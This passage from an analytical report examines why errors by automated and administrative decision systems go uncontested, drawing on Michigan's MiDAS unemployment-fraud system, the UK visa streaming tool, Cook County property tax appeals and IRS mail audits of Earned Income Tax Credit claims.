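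The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in its later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the notices did not properly tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The federal appeals court was less critical in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw. It ruled that two supervisors were immune from the lawsuit because no clearly established law forbade what they had done. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a right of appeal, and the agency had taken their money only months or years later. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and even a legally adequate notice can go unread.

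*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) reports 4,955 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which the person never sought one. Only about 7 per cent of these cases went through the appeals process.

The agency then reviewed the 62,784 cases that no one had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had handled. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the total at about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases. An earlier check of only some of the cases had found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate would have been a serious overestimate for the whole set.

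The later review provides rare evidence about errors that no one contested, and we can compare it with the appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports on an audit by the state's Auditor General in which judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings. If that share held for all 4,955 appealed cases, judges rejected about 4,560 findings. The later review reversed almost ten times as many. Around 9 per cent of the people with a wrong finding had appealed, compared with 2 per cent of those whose finding stood.

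These figures partly support Shavell's argument that people who were wronged are more likely to appeal. They also show that this sorting can achieve little when most people don't appeal. The overturn rate was a good warning that something had gone wrong with MiDAS, but it overstated the error rate among the other cases by about 20 percentage points. A count of successful appeals would have missed roughly nine errors in ten. The comparison is rough because the audit may have covered different cases and claimants often gave judges facts that the agency had not seen.

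In most of the reversed fraud findings, the state says, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. These cases combined a favourable error, the overpayment, with an unfavourable one, the finding of fraud. Mendyk, for example, accepted that she had reported the wrong wages and disputed only that she had done so deliberately. Someone in her position could easily conclude that the agency was right, which may have discouraged some people from appealing.

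Redress came mainly through lawsuits and took years. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle one case, Zynda v. Arwood, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. By August 2017, it had begun refunding $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. A second case, a class action, settled for $20 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

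The class action reached far fewer people than MiDAS had harmed. The agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, which left 8,205 eligible. They still had to file a claim, and only 3,206 did. People who had missed the original notice could therefore miss the offer of compensation too.

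### Errors visible only by comparison

The MiDAS claimants could have recognised the error if they had read the notice, because they knew what they had earned. A rejected job applicant often can't tell that an error has occurred. Suppose 500 men and 500 women with equivalent qualifications apply to a company, and its screening software rejects 300 of the men and 400 of the women. Each rejected woman receives a letter saying that the company has chosen other candidates. Neither the letter nor her own application reveals the problem, which appears only when someone compares the two groups.

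Even with all the records, a rejected woman could not easily prove her own case. If the software had rejected women at the same rate as men, it would still have rejected 300 of them, so about 100 of the 400 rejections are due to the difference in treatment. There may be no way to tell which 100. A reviewer who looks at one woman's application could reasonably conclude that her rejection was within the normal range, and could reach the same conclusion about each of the 400.

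An explanation of her own result would not solve this. Lyons and colleagues discuss a tool called a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse a model's prediction. A flipset might show the applicant that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, but not that the software had applied a lower standard to the men. Critics of this approach also point out that it assumes the original decision was correct. From 2027, Colorado's new law will entitle her to a description of the decision and the technology's part in it. That should at least reveal that software was involved, but she would still need the other applicants' results to compare with her own.

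Targeted advertising gives people even less to contest. If software shows a job advertisement to 40,000 men and 20,000 women in a city, the women who don't see it may not know that the job existed. They never applied, so they receive no rejection, and an employer who looked only at complaints from applicants would not hear from them.

Noticing an error may also require checking an official record that the person has never seen. The Department for Work and Pensions underpaid 5 in every 100 State Pension claims in the financial year ending in 2026. A major cause was missing entries for Home Responsibilities Protection, a scheme that until 2010 protected the pensions of people who stayed at home to care for others. Someone whose record lacks these entries gets a smaller pension and may assume that the amount is right. The government has started to identify people who may be affected and invite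 them to apply for a correction, but they still have to respond.

### What auditors, journalists and campaigners can find

Other people can sometimes discover what the affected individuals cannot, as with the UK's "streaming tool" for visa applications. SCL's *Home Office to change visa streaming algorithm* reports that the Home Office used the tool from 2015 to give every applicant for an entry visa a red, amber or green risk rating. Applicants rated red faced closer scrutiny and longer waits, and were much more likely to be refused, according to the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity.

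An applicant who was refused could dispute the official's reasons, but would have had difficulty showing that a rating had influenced them. JCWI and Foxglove, a group specialising in data privacy law, challenged the tool itself, arguing that it discriminated by nationality and created a feedback loop. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) describes the alleged loop, in which officials were more likely to refuse people with "suspect" nationalities, and the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to keep those nationalities on the list.

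Suppose officials refuse 10 per cent of applicants from each of two countries. They then examine one country's applicants more sceptically and refuse 20 per cent of them. Even if all the additional refusals are wrong, that country appears twice as risky. Any wrong refusal that nobody overturns stays in the figures as apparent evidence that the extra scrutiny was justified.

The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process. It did so before a judicial review hearing, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), so no court ruled on the allegations. The legal action began in October 2017, according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The tool was in use for about five years.

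A legal challenge works best against a rule that applies to many people and breaks a recognised law. The campaigners against the Home Office's visa algorithm argued that nobody should receive a rating based on nationality, so they did not need to know which refusals were wrong. For the same reason, their success did not show how many refusals were wrong or who should have received a visa. They also had to know that the tool existed. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* notes that even then, little was known about how it worked.

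Group litigation is also harder if a court decides that the members' cases are too different. In the federal lawsuit over MiDAS, the judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class. That left a few individual claims, which depended on particular people's emails and addresses, and the case largely stopped addressing how the system had treated everyone else.

Journalists can connect cases that judges see one at a time. Government Technology used appeal rulings and internal records to investigate MiDAS. It found that by the spring and early summer of 2014, claimants were disproving fraud allegations before judges with documents the agency should already have had in its system. The records suggested that some data had been lost or corrupted in the move to MiDAS. But the investigation relied partly on appeals, so a fault that affected only people who never appealed would have been harder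 to trace.

Auditors depend least on complaints and are the most likely to find errors that favour the recipient. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that state auditors found the same Michigan agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including to people in prison. However, an audit covers only what auditors set out to examine. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), for example, did not cover underpayments. Auditors can also find a problem repeatedly without anyone fixing it. The same report records that the UK's public auditors had qualified their opinion on the benefit accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error.

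All of these investigators are more likely to notice a large pattern than a single mistake. If a visa official misread one applicant's bank statement, a campaign group would have no reason to look at the file, and an auditor would find the error only if the file was in the sample.

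## Who files: property tax assessments in Cook County

A property tax office values every home in its area, and each owner's bill depends on that value. When a home sells, anyone can compare the official value with the sale price, whether or not the owner appealed. This comparison gives an independent measure of error, which the Medicare Advantage figures lacked. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and is the second most populous county in the United States, publishes its valuations, sales and appeals.

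### How the county values homes

Until 2018, the Cook County Assessor's Office ran a separate linear regression for each township. It used recent sales to estimate how much each feature, such as size or age, added to a home's price, and applied these estimates to homes that had not sold. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) explains why this overvalued cheap homes. Suppose an extra bedroom adds $30,000 to a home's price in a prosperous neighbourhood and $5,000 in a poor one. A single township-wide figure of $20,000 is too low for the first home and too high for the second. Staff then adjusted individual values by hand, kept no proper statistics on these changes, and refused requests for documents about their method.

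A new assessor took office in December 2018. From 2021, the office used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The model can learn that a bedroom is worth more in one place than another without anyone specifying this. The office also added data such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport, and staff still checked values by hand. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern and western suburbs in 2023.

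### Measuring over-assessment with sale prices

The assessed value of a home in Cook County is supposed to be 10 per cent of its market value. Researchers therefore multiply it by ten and compare it with the price:

assessment ratio = (assessed value × 10) / sale price

Cook County assesses homes at 10 per cent of market value, so an assessed value of $24,000 implies a market value of $240,000. If that home sells for $200,000, the ratio of implied value to sale price is 1.2, and the county has overvalued it by 20 per cent. If cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones, the assessments are regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay tax at a higher rate on what their homes are worth.

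Liu measures this with the slope between the logarithm of the ratio and the logarithm of the price. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope is regressive. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, which means a $543,000 home has a ratio about 35 per cent lower than a $200,000 home in the same township. The 2021 reassessment roughly halved the slope, and the average error in Chicago's assessments fell from 40 per cent in 2018 to 28 per cent. The slope barely changed in the suburbs. The northern suburbs already had fairly accurate values, and in the southern suburbs rising prices had corrected some of the over-assessment of cheap homes before the new model came into use.

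Sale prices measure home values imperfectly. They exist only for homes that sell, and a home that happens to sell for an unusually low price will look both cheap and over-assessed, which exaggerates the slope. Liu also had only three regions to compare, so the estimate for Chicago is less certain than one might expect from a sample of 176,567 sales.

### Two chances to appeal

*A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Pappas, 2025), a study by the county treasurer's office, describes the two main stages of appeal. After the Assessor publishes new values, owners have a month to ask that office for an internal review. Once the Assessor has certified the revised values, owners have another month to appeal to the Board of Review, an independent county office, even if they skipped the first stage. The Board charges no fee, and homeowners do not need a lawyer at either stage. Owners who lose at the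 Board can go to a state appeal board or a court, which can take years. A reduction normally lasts until the next reassessment, so owners save the most by appealing in a reassessment year.

The Assessor mails new assessments only to owners whose values have gone up. An owner whose value is too high but hasn't gone up gets no such prompt. She may also misjudge whether she has a case. The Assessor's website encourages people to appeal if the office's estimate is significantly more than their home could sell for. But in Liu's sample the typical ratio of estimate to sale price was about 0.86, so an owner with a ratio of 0.95 pays more than her share even though the county has valued her home below its price. She can appeal on the ground that the county values similar homes lower, but she has to look up those homes to find out.

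### Who appeals

The treasurer's office analysed more than 2 million appeals by homeowners and businesses from 2021 to 2023. It grouped homes by the median household income of their census tract, a small area used for statistics. The last column is the product of the first two rates.

| Median income of tract | Assessments appealed | Appeals that won a reduction | All assessments reduced on appeal |
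|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11.0% | 38.2% | 4.2% |
| $50,000–$74,999 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 6.9% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25.5% | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35.3% | 40.1% | 14.2% |
| $150,000 or more | 45.7% | 43.6% | 19.9% |

Owners in the richest tracts were almost five times as likely to get a reduction as those in the poorest. Nearly all of this difference comes from filing rates, since owners in the richest tracts appealed more than four times as often but won only a slightly larger share of their appeals. Yet cheaper homes in Chicago had higher assessment ratios on average, even after the 2021 reassessment. If errors determined who appealed, we would expect owners in poorer areas to file at least as often as those in richer ones.

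Some evidence suggests that owners consider their assessments when deciding whether to appeal. Pappas notes that the 2021 reassessment lowered the initial values of many homes in poorer parts of Chicago, which probably reduced appeals there. In at least ten predominantly Black areas of the city, the appeal rate fell by half or more between the 2018 and 2021 reassessments. Some of the gap in the table may therefore exist because some owners had less to complain about.

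This cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared where the county had set values too high. Liu found that the 2023 values in the southern suburbs were above sale prices in the neighbourhoods where prices had previously risen fastest, mostly the cheapest ones. Yet owners in the poorest southern tracts appealed 16 per cent of their assessments that year, compared with 60 per cent in the richest.

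Richer owners also have more money at stake. At Chicago's effective tax rate of about 1.69 per cent in 2022, overvaluing a $150,000 home by 10 per cent costs its owner about $250 a year, while the same percentage error on a $1 million home costs $1,690. Lawyers usually take a share of the savings, so they have more reason to look for clients in expensive neighbourhoods. A high appeal rate among the rich therefore partly reflects these financial incentives, not just better education or more free time.

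The racial gap is also large. Owners appealed 35.5 per cent of assessments in majority-white tracts, 14.1 per cent in majority-Latino tracts and 10.9 per cent in majority-Black tracts. White neighbourhoods still had higher appeal rates than Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the same income band, so income does not fully explain the gap.

Some of it may be due to condominiums, whose associations often appeal for every owner in the building. More than 71 per cent of the county's condominium properties are in majority-white tracts. In the Loop, a wealthy area of central Chicago, the appeal rate was 96 per cent. The rate was 46 per cent, above the city average, in Oakland, a mostly Black area with a median income of about $28,000 and many successful condominium appeals. When an association files, individual residents don't have to spot the error or meet the deadline themselves.

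Liu's analysis of 3.7 million assessments from 2021 to 2024 compares homes of the same property class, which should remove much of the effect of condominiums. It counts only appeals to the Assessor, which owners filed for 13 per cent of assessments. Owners were 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal when a home's assessed value was 2.7 times as high. For homes of equal assessed value, owners were 5.4 points less likely to appeal in a neighbourhood where everyone was Black or Hispanic than in one where nobody was. Appellants in the first kind of neighbourhood were 12.4 points less likely to hire an agent, although hiring did not clearly depend on the home's value.

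### How one owner's reduction raises other bills

School districts, park districts and other local bodies decide how much tax to collect, and the county divides that sum among owners according to their assessments. Suppose ten owners have homes assessed at $20,000 each and together must pay $40,000, or $4,000 each. If one owner gets her assessment cut to $15,000, her bill falls to $3,077 and the other nine rise to $4,103. If her original assessment was too high, the others had been paying too little, but if it was right, they now pay too much, even though their own assessments are accurate and have not changed.

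Businesses won the largest reductions from 2021 to 2023. According to Pappas, appeals cut business taxes by $3.3 billion and moved $1.9 billion of that onto homeowners, whose bills were 6.9 per cent higher as a result. Most of the rest was in special districts where lower values reduce the tax collected instead of shifting it. Homeowners' bills rose by 9.8 per cent in the poorest tracts and 5.2 per cent in the richest. In reassessment years, homeowners who appealed paid 6.9 per cent more on average, and those who did not paid 14.1 per cent more.

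The poorest tracts lost more partly because businesses make up a larger share of their tax base. In reassessment years, homeowners who did not appeal paid 18.7 per cent more in the poorest tracts and 13.6 per cent more in the richest, so what homeowners paid depended on where they lived as well as whether they appealed.

These figures come from a simulation of what bills would have been without appeals. The treasurer's office did not check whether the reductions were justified, though some probably were. A separate review commissioned by the county found that the Assessor had overvalued Chicago businesses as a whole, and that the Board's decisions brought their valuations to about the right level overall, although the most valuable businesses ended up undervalued.

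### Whether appeals made assessments less fair

Appeals can correct errors and still make a tax more regressive. Suppose two expensive homes have assessment ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, and two cheap homes both have ratios of 1.3. The owner of the first expensive home appeals and gets its ratio lowered to 1.0, the correct level. The average distance from the correct ratio falls from 0.225 to 0.175, so the assessments are more accurate overall. But the gap between expensive and cheap homes grows, because the average ratio of the expensive homes falls from 1.05 to 0.95 while the cheap homes stay at 1.3.

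*The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) reports Daniel McMillen's 2013 finding that appeals in Cook County made assessments more uniform but also more regressive, largely because few appeals came from the most over-assessed homes. It also cites several studies, including Robert Ross (2017), that linked a larger minority population in a neighbourhood to fewer appeals, less success or smaller reductions.

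In Liu's data, however, appeals do not seem to have undone the gain in fairness from the new model, even though owners of expensive homes filed more of them. The 2021 reassessment of Chicago improved the slope by an estimated 0.216 in the values the Assessor first mailed, 0.219 after appeals to the Assessor, and 0.216 after appeals to the Board.

However, McMillen compared assessments before and after appeals, while Liu estimated how much the new model improved assessments. If appeals had worsened the slope by 0.05 both before and after 2021, they would have made assessments more regressive in every year, but the improvement would be the same with or without appeals.

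Liu's data can only partly test this. In years without a reassessment, the mailed value is normally the previous year's final value, so it already reflects earlier successful appeals. The clearest comparison is 2021, when Chicago's values were new. The estimates for that year's four quarters are also nearly identical before and after appeals. But the sample includes only single-family homes that sold, so it leaves out the condominiums that raise appeal rates in rich areas.

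Appeals may also have had less effect by 2021 than in earlier decades. For 2002 to 2015, Avenancio-León and Howard report an average appeal rate of 14.6 per cent, a success rate of 67.4 per cent and a reduction of 12.0 per cent for each success. Multiplied together, these averages imply that appeals to the Assessor cut values by about 1.2 per cent overall. Liu's figure for 2021 to 2024 is 0.9 per cent, even though it also includes the Board's reductions.

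Neither study suggests that appeals made the tax fairer to owners of cheap homes. The Assessor made it fairer to them in Chicago by using a better model and richer data, and by measuring home values by sale prices instead of appeal results.

### Who wins

The studies' findings on race and success on appeal also seem to conflict. Avenancio-León and Howard found that Black and Hispanic owners who appealed were less likely to win, while Liu found that appellants in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to win.

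| | Avenancio-León and Howard | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2002–2015 | 2021–2024 |
| Measure of race | The individual owner | Black and Hispanic share of the neighbourhood |
| Comparison | Owners in the same neighbourhood and year | Homes of equal assessed value, allowing for township, property class and year |
| Chance of winning | 2.2 points lower for Black owners | 7.7 points higher if all residents are Black or Hispanic than if none are |
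| Size of reduction | 0.48 points smaller for Black owners who won | 2.1 points larger across all appellants in the same comparison |

Both findings could be true, even for the same year. Suppose the county overvalues most homes in a mainly Black neighbourhood and few in a mainly white one. Appellants in the Black neighbourhood would have stronger cases and could win more often, even if Black owners there did worse than their white neighbours. Avenancio-León and Howard's method would detect the difference between neighbours but removes the difference between neighbourhoods. Liu's data do not identify individual owners' race, so Liu could detect only the difference between neighbourhoods.

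The owners who appeal may also differ between neighbourhoods. If owners in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods file only when the error is obvious, weaker cases never reach a reviewer and the success rate rises. Liu suggests this explanation but could not test it, because the analysis does not show how over-assessed homes were when their owners did not appeal.

Differences in win rates also depend on whether a study controls for home value. The treasurer's study did not, and it found that owners in majority-Black tracts won 43.8 per cent of their appeals in reassessment years, compared with 48.4 per cent in majority-white tracts. The median assessed value of appealed homes was $17,000 in Black neighbourhoods and $32,208 in white ones. By Liu's estimates, a difference of that size alone would lower the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Appellants in Black neighbourhoods can therefore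 win less often overall but more often than appellants elsewhere with equally valued homes.

The county also changed its valuation model between the two periods, and nobody has used newer records to repeat the comparison between neighbours. None of these studies had an expert re-decide the appeals, so a difference in success rates could reflect the quality of the evidence, the size of the original error or unequal treatment by reviewers.

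Avenancio-León and Howard estimate that each year's appeals widened the gap in assessment ratios between Black and white neighbours by about 0.2 percentage points. Over a typical ownership of 14 years, this would account for about half of the gap they found between neighbours. The calculation assumes the advantage from each appeal accumulates, but a reassessment that starts afresh from sales data might remove some of it.

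### Missing information and expected discrimination

In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (2024), Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon tested why some homeowners don't file. Their experiment was in Indianapolis, so it can only suggest what happens in Cook County. In the group that received no help, Black and Hispanic homeowners were 16 per cent less likely to appeal than others, although they were 75 per cent more likely to say they wanted to. Only 40 per cent of them had known they could appeal, compared with 64 per cent of other homeowners.

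The researchers randomly offered some homeowners information about the average savings from an appeal. A second group also received a step-by-step guide to filing. A third received both, plus a form of insurance that paid out if they appealed and saved less than $75.

Black and Hispanic homeowners did not respond to the information about average savings, but the insurance raised their appeal rate by 14.4 percentage points over the guide alone. Other homeowners responded to the information but not to the insurance. Holz and colleagues conclude that Black and Hispanic homeowners expected the county to discriminate against them. An owner who expected discrimination would doubt that the average savings applied to her, but she could rely on the insurance because it paid regardless of race.

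Before the experiment, Black and Hispanic homeowners expected larger financial benefits from appealing than other homeowners did, which fits this explanation less well. They may have thought that a successful appeal would save them a lot but that their chance of success was low. A guaranteed payment might also matter more to someone who can't spare an evening for an appeal that fails. The researchers report ruling out differences in home values and in the mental effort of filing, which makes some alternative explanations less likely.

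In the group without help, women were 43 per cent less likely than men to file. Learning the average savings was enough to close this gap, which suggests that many women had underestimated what an appeal was worth.

The offers greatly increased appeals among all groups, but successful appeals increased only among homeowners who were neither Black nor Hispanic. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote to county assessors, posing as homeowners who wanted help with an appeal. Assessors were less likely to answer Black and Hispanic homeowners, and mentioning evidence that the assessment was too high, such as a recent appraisal, did not shrink the difference.

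## Who never answers: mail audits of low-income taxpayers

A Cook County homeowner who does nothing keeps the assessment the county gave her. But if a low-paid worker doesn't answer a mail audit from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, she loses money she has claimed, often several thousand dollars. Many people never answer these audits. If one of them was entitled to the money, the IRS has made a wrong decision, but it records the same result as for a false claim.

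### The credit and the audit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is the largest US wage subsidy for poor households. The IRS pays it even to workers who owe no tax. The amount depends on their earnings and number of "qualifying children." A child must meet tests of age and relationship and live with the claimant for more than half the year. Claimants judge their own eligibility when they file their tax returns, and the official guide to the rules is 38 pages long. The rules are especially hard to apply for unmarried parents whose children live in more than one household.

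*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) describes correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. The IRS first checks returns that claim children for the earned income tax credit (EITC) against other records and the person's past returns. From 2008 to 2015, about 78 per cent of EITC returns raised no concern. The IRS gives the others a risk score, an important factor in choosing whom to audit. If a worker is chosen, a computer generates a letter four to eight weeks after she files, telling her that her refund is on hold and that she has 30 days to send evidence. She might need a birth certificate to prove that a child is hers and school records to prove that the child lives with her.

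If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS writes again, and after about six months it disallows the whole credit. It does the same if the letter comes back undelivered and a search for a newer address fails. If she sends too little evidence, it asks for more. It then sends her a report of the proposed changes to sign. If she doesn't sign, the IRS sends a notice giving her 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. After a disallowance, she has to file an extra form to claim the credit in a later year. The IRS can also ban her from claiming it for two years if it finds that she recklessly disregarded the rules, or for ten if she did so wilfully.

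### How the audits end

Guyton and colleagues, most of whom worked for the IRS or the Treasury, studied how an audit changes what people do afterwards. They compared audited returns with returns that had similar risk scores but were not audited, partly because of chance factors such as how many returns arrived at that point in the season. Their sample covers single people and heads of household from 2008 to 2015, and includes audits of 219,504 people with self-employment income and 290,774 wage earners. It excludes the highest risk scores because the IRS audits almost all of those returns, which leaves no comparison group.

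| Outcome of the audit | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed, letter undelivered | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| Disallowed, no response | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Disallowed, some response but no final reply | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Disallowed, taxpayer signed to agree | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Disallowed, taxpayer stated disagreement | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Allowed in full or in part | 8.1% | 9.5% |

The first three outcomes account for about three-quarters of the audits. An earlier version of the paper, by Guyton and colleagues (2019), used a larger sample and put the share at just over 75 per cent. In all of these cases the IRS disallowed the credit because it had not received sufficient proof, without establishing that the claim was wrong. The missing signatures in the third row don't show whether those claims were wrong either, since there is no penalty for not signing and a person who accepts the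 result has little reason to return the form.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that helps taxpayers and reports to Congress on their problems, gives later figures in *EITC Audits*. The IRS closed nearly 260,000 EITC audits in fiscal year 2022. Almost 38 per cent ended with no response, and another 25 per cent ended by default, meaning that the taxpayer took part but neither agreed with the result nor appealed. The IRS left nearly 18 per cent of the returns unchanged. Of the remaining taxpayers, only 1,223, or about 0.6 per cent, petitioned the Tax Court, a far lower rate than that of appeals against Medicare Advantage denials.

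Paid professionals had prepared 55 per cent of the audited returns, but only 3 per cent of the taxpayers who had hired them were professionally represented in the audit. Many preparers lack the qualifications to represent clients before the IRS. Most people therefore had to rely on a telephone line, where 44 per cent of callers reached a person between October 2022 and July 2023.

The Advocate's page still gave the 2022 figures when the office updated it in February 2026, but the IRS has changed a great deal since 2022. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027* puts the IRS workforce at about 102,000 before the 2025 filing season and 74,000 at the start of the 2026 season, a fall of 27 per cent. In the 2026 season, staff answered 34 per cent of calls to the IRS's compliance and other specialist lines. That figure covers many lines, so it doesn't show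 whether people under audit find it harder to get through than they did in 2023. The cuts could also reduce the number of audits. The IRS had already lowered its EITC mail audits from roughly 500,000 a year to about 350,000 by 2017.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes a bill that would let Tax Court judges accept a late petition for good cause, such as a medical emergency, but would not help taxpayers who never petition. At the time of the report, the bill had passed the House and was pending in the Senate.

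### How many silent taxpayers were eligible

Suppose the IRS was right about every wage earner whose claim it allowed and every one who signed to agree. The audit results alone would then put the share of audited wage earners with an at least partly valid claim anywhere from 9.5 per cent, if all the others were ineligible, to about 84 per cent, if they were all eligible.

The National Research Program offers a better way to measure errors. Between 2008 and 2016, the IRS used it to audit about 15,000 returns a year, which it chose at random within groups of taxpayers. The letter tells taxpayers that their return was chosen at random and may contain no errors. An auditor then works through the return with the taxpayer by telephone or in person, so fewer people drop out. The IRS estimates that between 43 and 50 per cent of all EITC claimants claimed too much for 2006 to 2008.

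Mail audits should find more errors than this because they target riskier returns. Almost all of Guyton and colleagues' sample had scores in the top 3 per cent of EITC claims. But someone who claims too much may still be eligible for part of the credit, such as a mother who claims for two children and can prove that only one lives with her. In the mail audits, the IRS allowed part of the credit in only 0.6 per cent of cases and disallowed all of it in more than 90 per cent.

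A 2004 Taxpayer Advocate Service study of people who asked the IRS to reconsider an audit found that 40 per cent of those who dealt only with IRS examiners received additional credit, as did 45 per cent of those the Advocate's office helped. These people had chosen to ask again, so they probably had better cases than those who did not.

The Advocate's office later looked at taxpayers who had gone to court. For *Study of Tax Court Cases In Which the IRS Conceded*, MacNabb (2012) drew a random sample of 256 of the 734 cases that the IRS had fully conceded without a trial in fiscal year 2010. On average, these taxpayers had claimed $3,479 and had an income of $17,024.

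In 162 of the 256 cases, taxpayers had spoken to the IRS an average of five times before they petitioned the court. The first letter named no employee, and each call went to the next available examiner, who might not have the file. In 50 cases, the examiner had rejected documents that an appeals officer or IRS lawyer later accepted, most often birth certificates and school records. In 32 of those cases, the IRS manual listed the documents as acceptable. Examiners had misapplied the law in 13 cases. Doubt about winning at trial was the recorded reason for conceding in only 13 cases, which suggests that the IRS usually conceded because the evidence had persuaded it.

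Most of these people had tried hard to answer, so they are a poor guide to those who stayed silent. The most relevant cases are the 33 in which taxpayers called and sent acceptable documents only after they had petitioned the court. The IRS conceded the credit in full in these cases, but it would probably have counted the taxpayers as nonrespondents if they had not petitioned. These cases show that some apparently silent taxpayers are eligible, but not how many, because MacNabb studied only people who went to court and won.

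Confusion about the letters could explain much of the non-response. Studies by the National Taxpayer Advocate from 2007 and 2012, cited by Guyton and colleagues, indicate that many people under a mail audit may not realise they are being audited or may not understand which documents to send. The letter also doesn't make clear whether the IRS doubts the amount of the credit or the person's right to any credit. The Advocate's office exists to help taxpayers, so it may be inclined to blame the process, but its account fits the cases in which people telephoned repeatedly and still didn't know what to send.

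### The case that silence means a wrong claim

Many people may stay silent because they know they can't prove their claim. As Guyton and colleagues point out, someone who has knowingly claimed a child who lives elsewhere has little reason to deal with the IRS. As in Shavell's argument, an eligible person has much more to gain from replying, since the average credit in the 2023 sample was worth between 20 and 30 per cent of income. Even someone who never received the letter should notice that the refund hasn't arrived.

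Some details of the returns support this reading. Only about 45 per cent of the wage earners in the 2023 sample had a W-2, the form on which an employer reports wages to the government. The 2019 version describes a random sample of EITC returns from wage earners, of whom about 97 per cent had one. People without the form may have worked for cash, but some may have invented wages to get the credit.

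However, not everyone with a wrong claim knows that it is wrong. Earlier studies of random audits estimated that between 28 and 50 per cent of EITC errors were intentional, though the proportion may be different in mail audits. A grandmother who mistakenly believes that her grandson qualifies has the same reason to reply as someone who is eligible. If many people like her stay silent, confusion or the effort of replying must be deterring them, and it would deter eligible people too.

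People's later claims don't settle whether they were eligible for the credit. A year after the audits, about 65 per cent of comparable unaudited wage earners claimed it. Relative to them, the share claiming fell by 40 percentage points among audited wage earners who had signed to agree with the disallowance, 31 points among those who had not responded, and 28 points among those whose letters were undelivered. Among the self-employed, the fall was between 31 and 35 points in all three groups. People who never received the letter can't have learned from it that they were ineligible, but losing the refund, or fear of losing another, may have been enough to stop them from claiming.

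The chance that a different taxpayer claimed a child on an audited return rose by 7 to 8 percentage points in the year after the audit. The new claimant may be the parent who should have claimed the child, in which case the audit caught a real error. But relatives who are all ineligible could also take turns claiming the same child.

Guyton and colleagues conclude that some taxpayers who don't reply are presumably eligible, but that the number is unknown. The IRS could estimate it by drawing a random sample of these taxpayers, finding them, and going through their claims with them, as it does in the National Research Program.

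These audits also provide little evidence about whether resources determine who replies, because nearly everyone in the sample was poor. Self-employed people who had used a paid preparer were slightly more likely to reply and to have their claims allowed. Preparers may have helped them respond, or people who paid for help may have had better records.

### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

Audit selection affects which groups have to reply. The IRS does not ask taxpayers for their race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They give a range because they had no record of race either and had to estimate it. They used 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from 2014, according to Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face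 tax audits, study finds*. Audits are rare, so the absolute gap was small, between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*.

Black workers' greater use of the EITC does not fully explain the gap. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of EITC claims but faced 43 per cent of EITC audits. These shares imply that a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

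Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this disparity to the IRS's choice to give finding people who overclaimed refundable credits priority over finding people who underpaid tax in other ways. They estimate that if the agency audited the same number of EITC claimants but looked for the largest total underpayments, a smaller share of those audited would be Black. The audits would deal more with business income and less with children. Each would cost more, but together they would find more unpaid tax.

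What a model is trained to predict can also shift audits between income groups. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied this using data from random and risk-selected audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS had historically used a classifier, a model that predicts whether a return contains an error. More flexible classifiers shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Models that predicted the size of the error instead shifted audits back towards high-income taxpayers.

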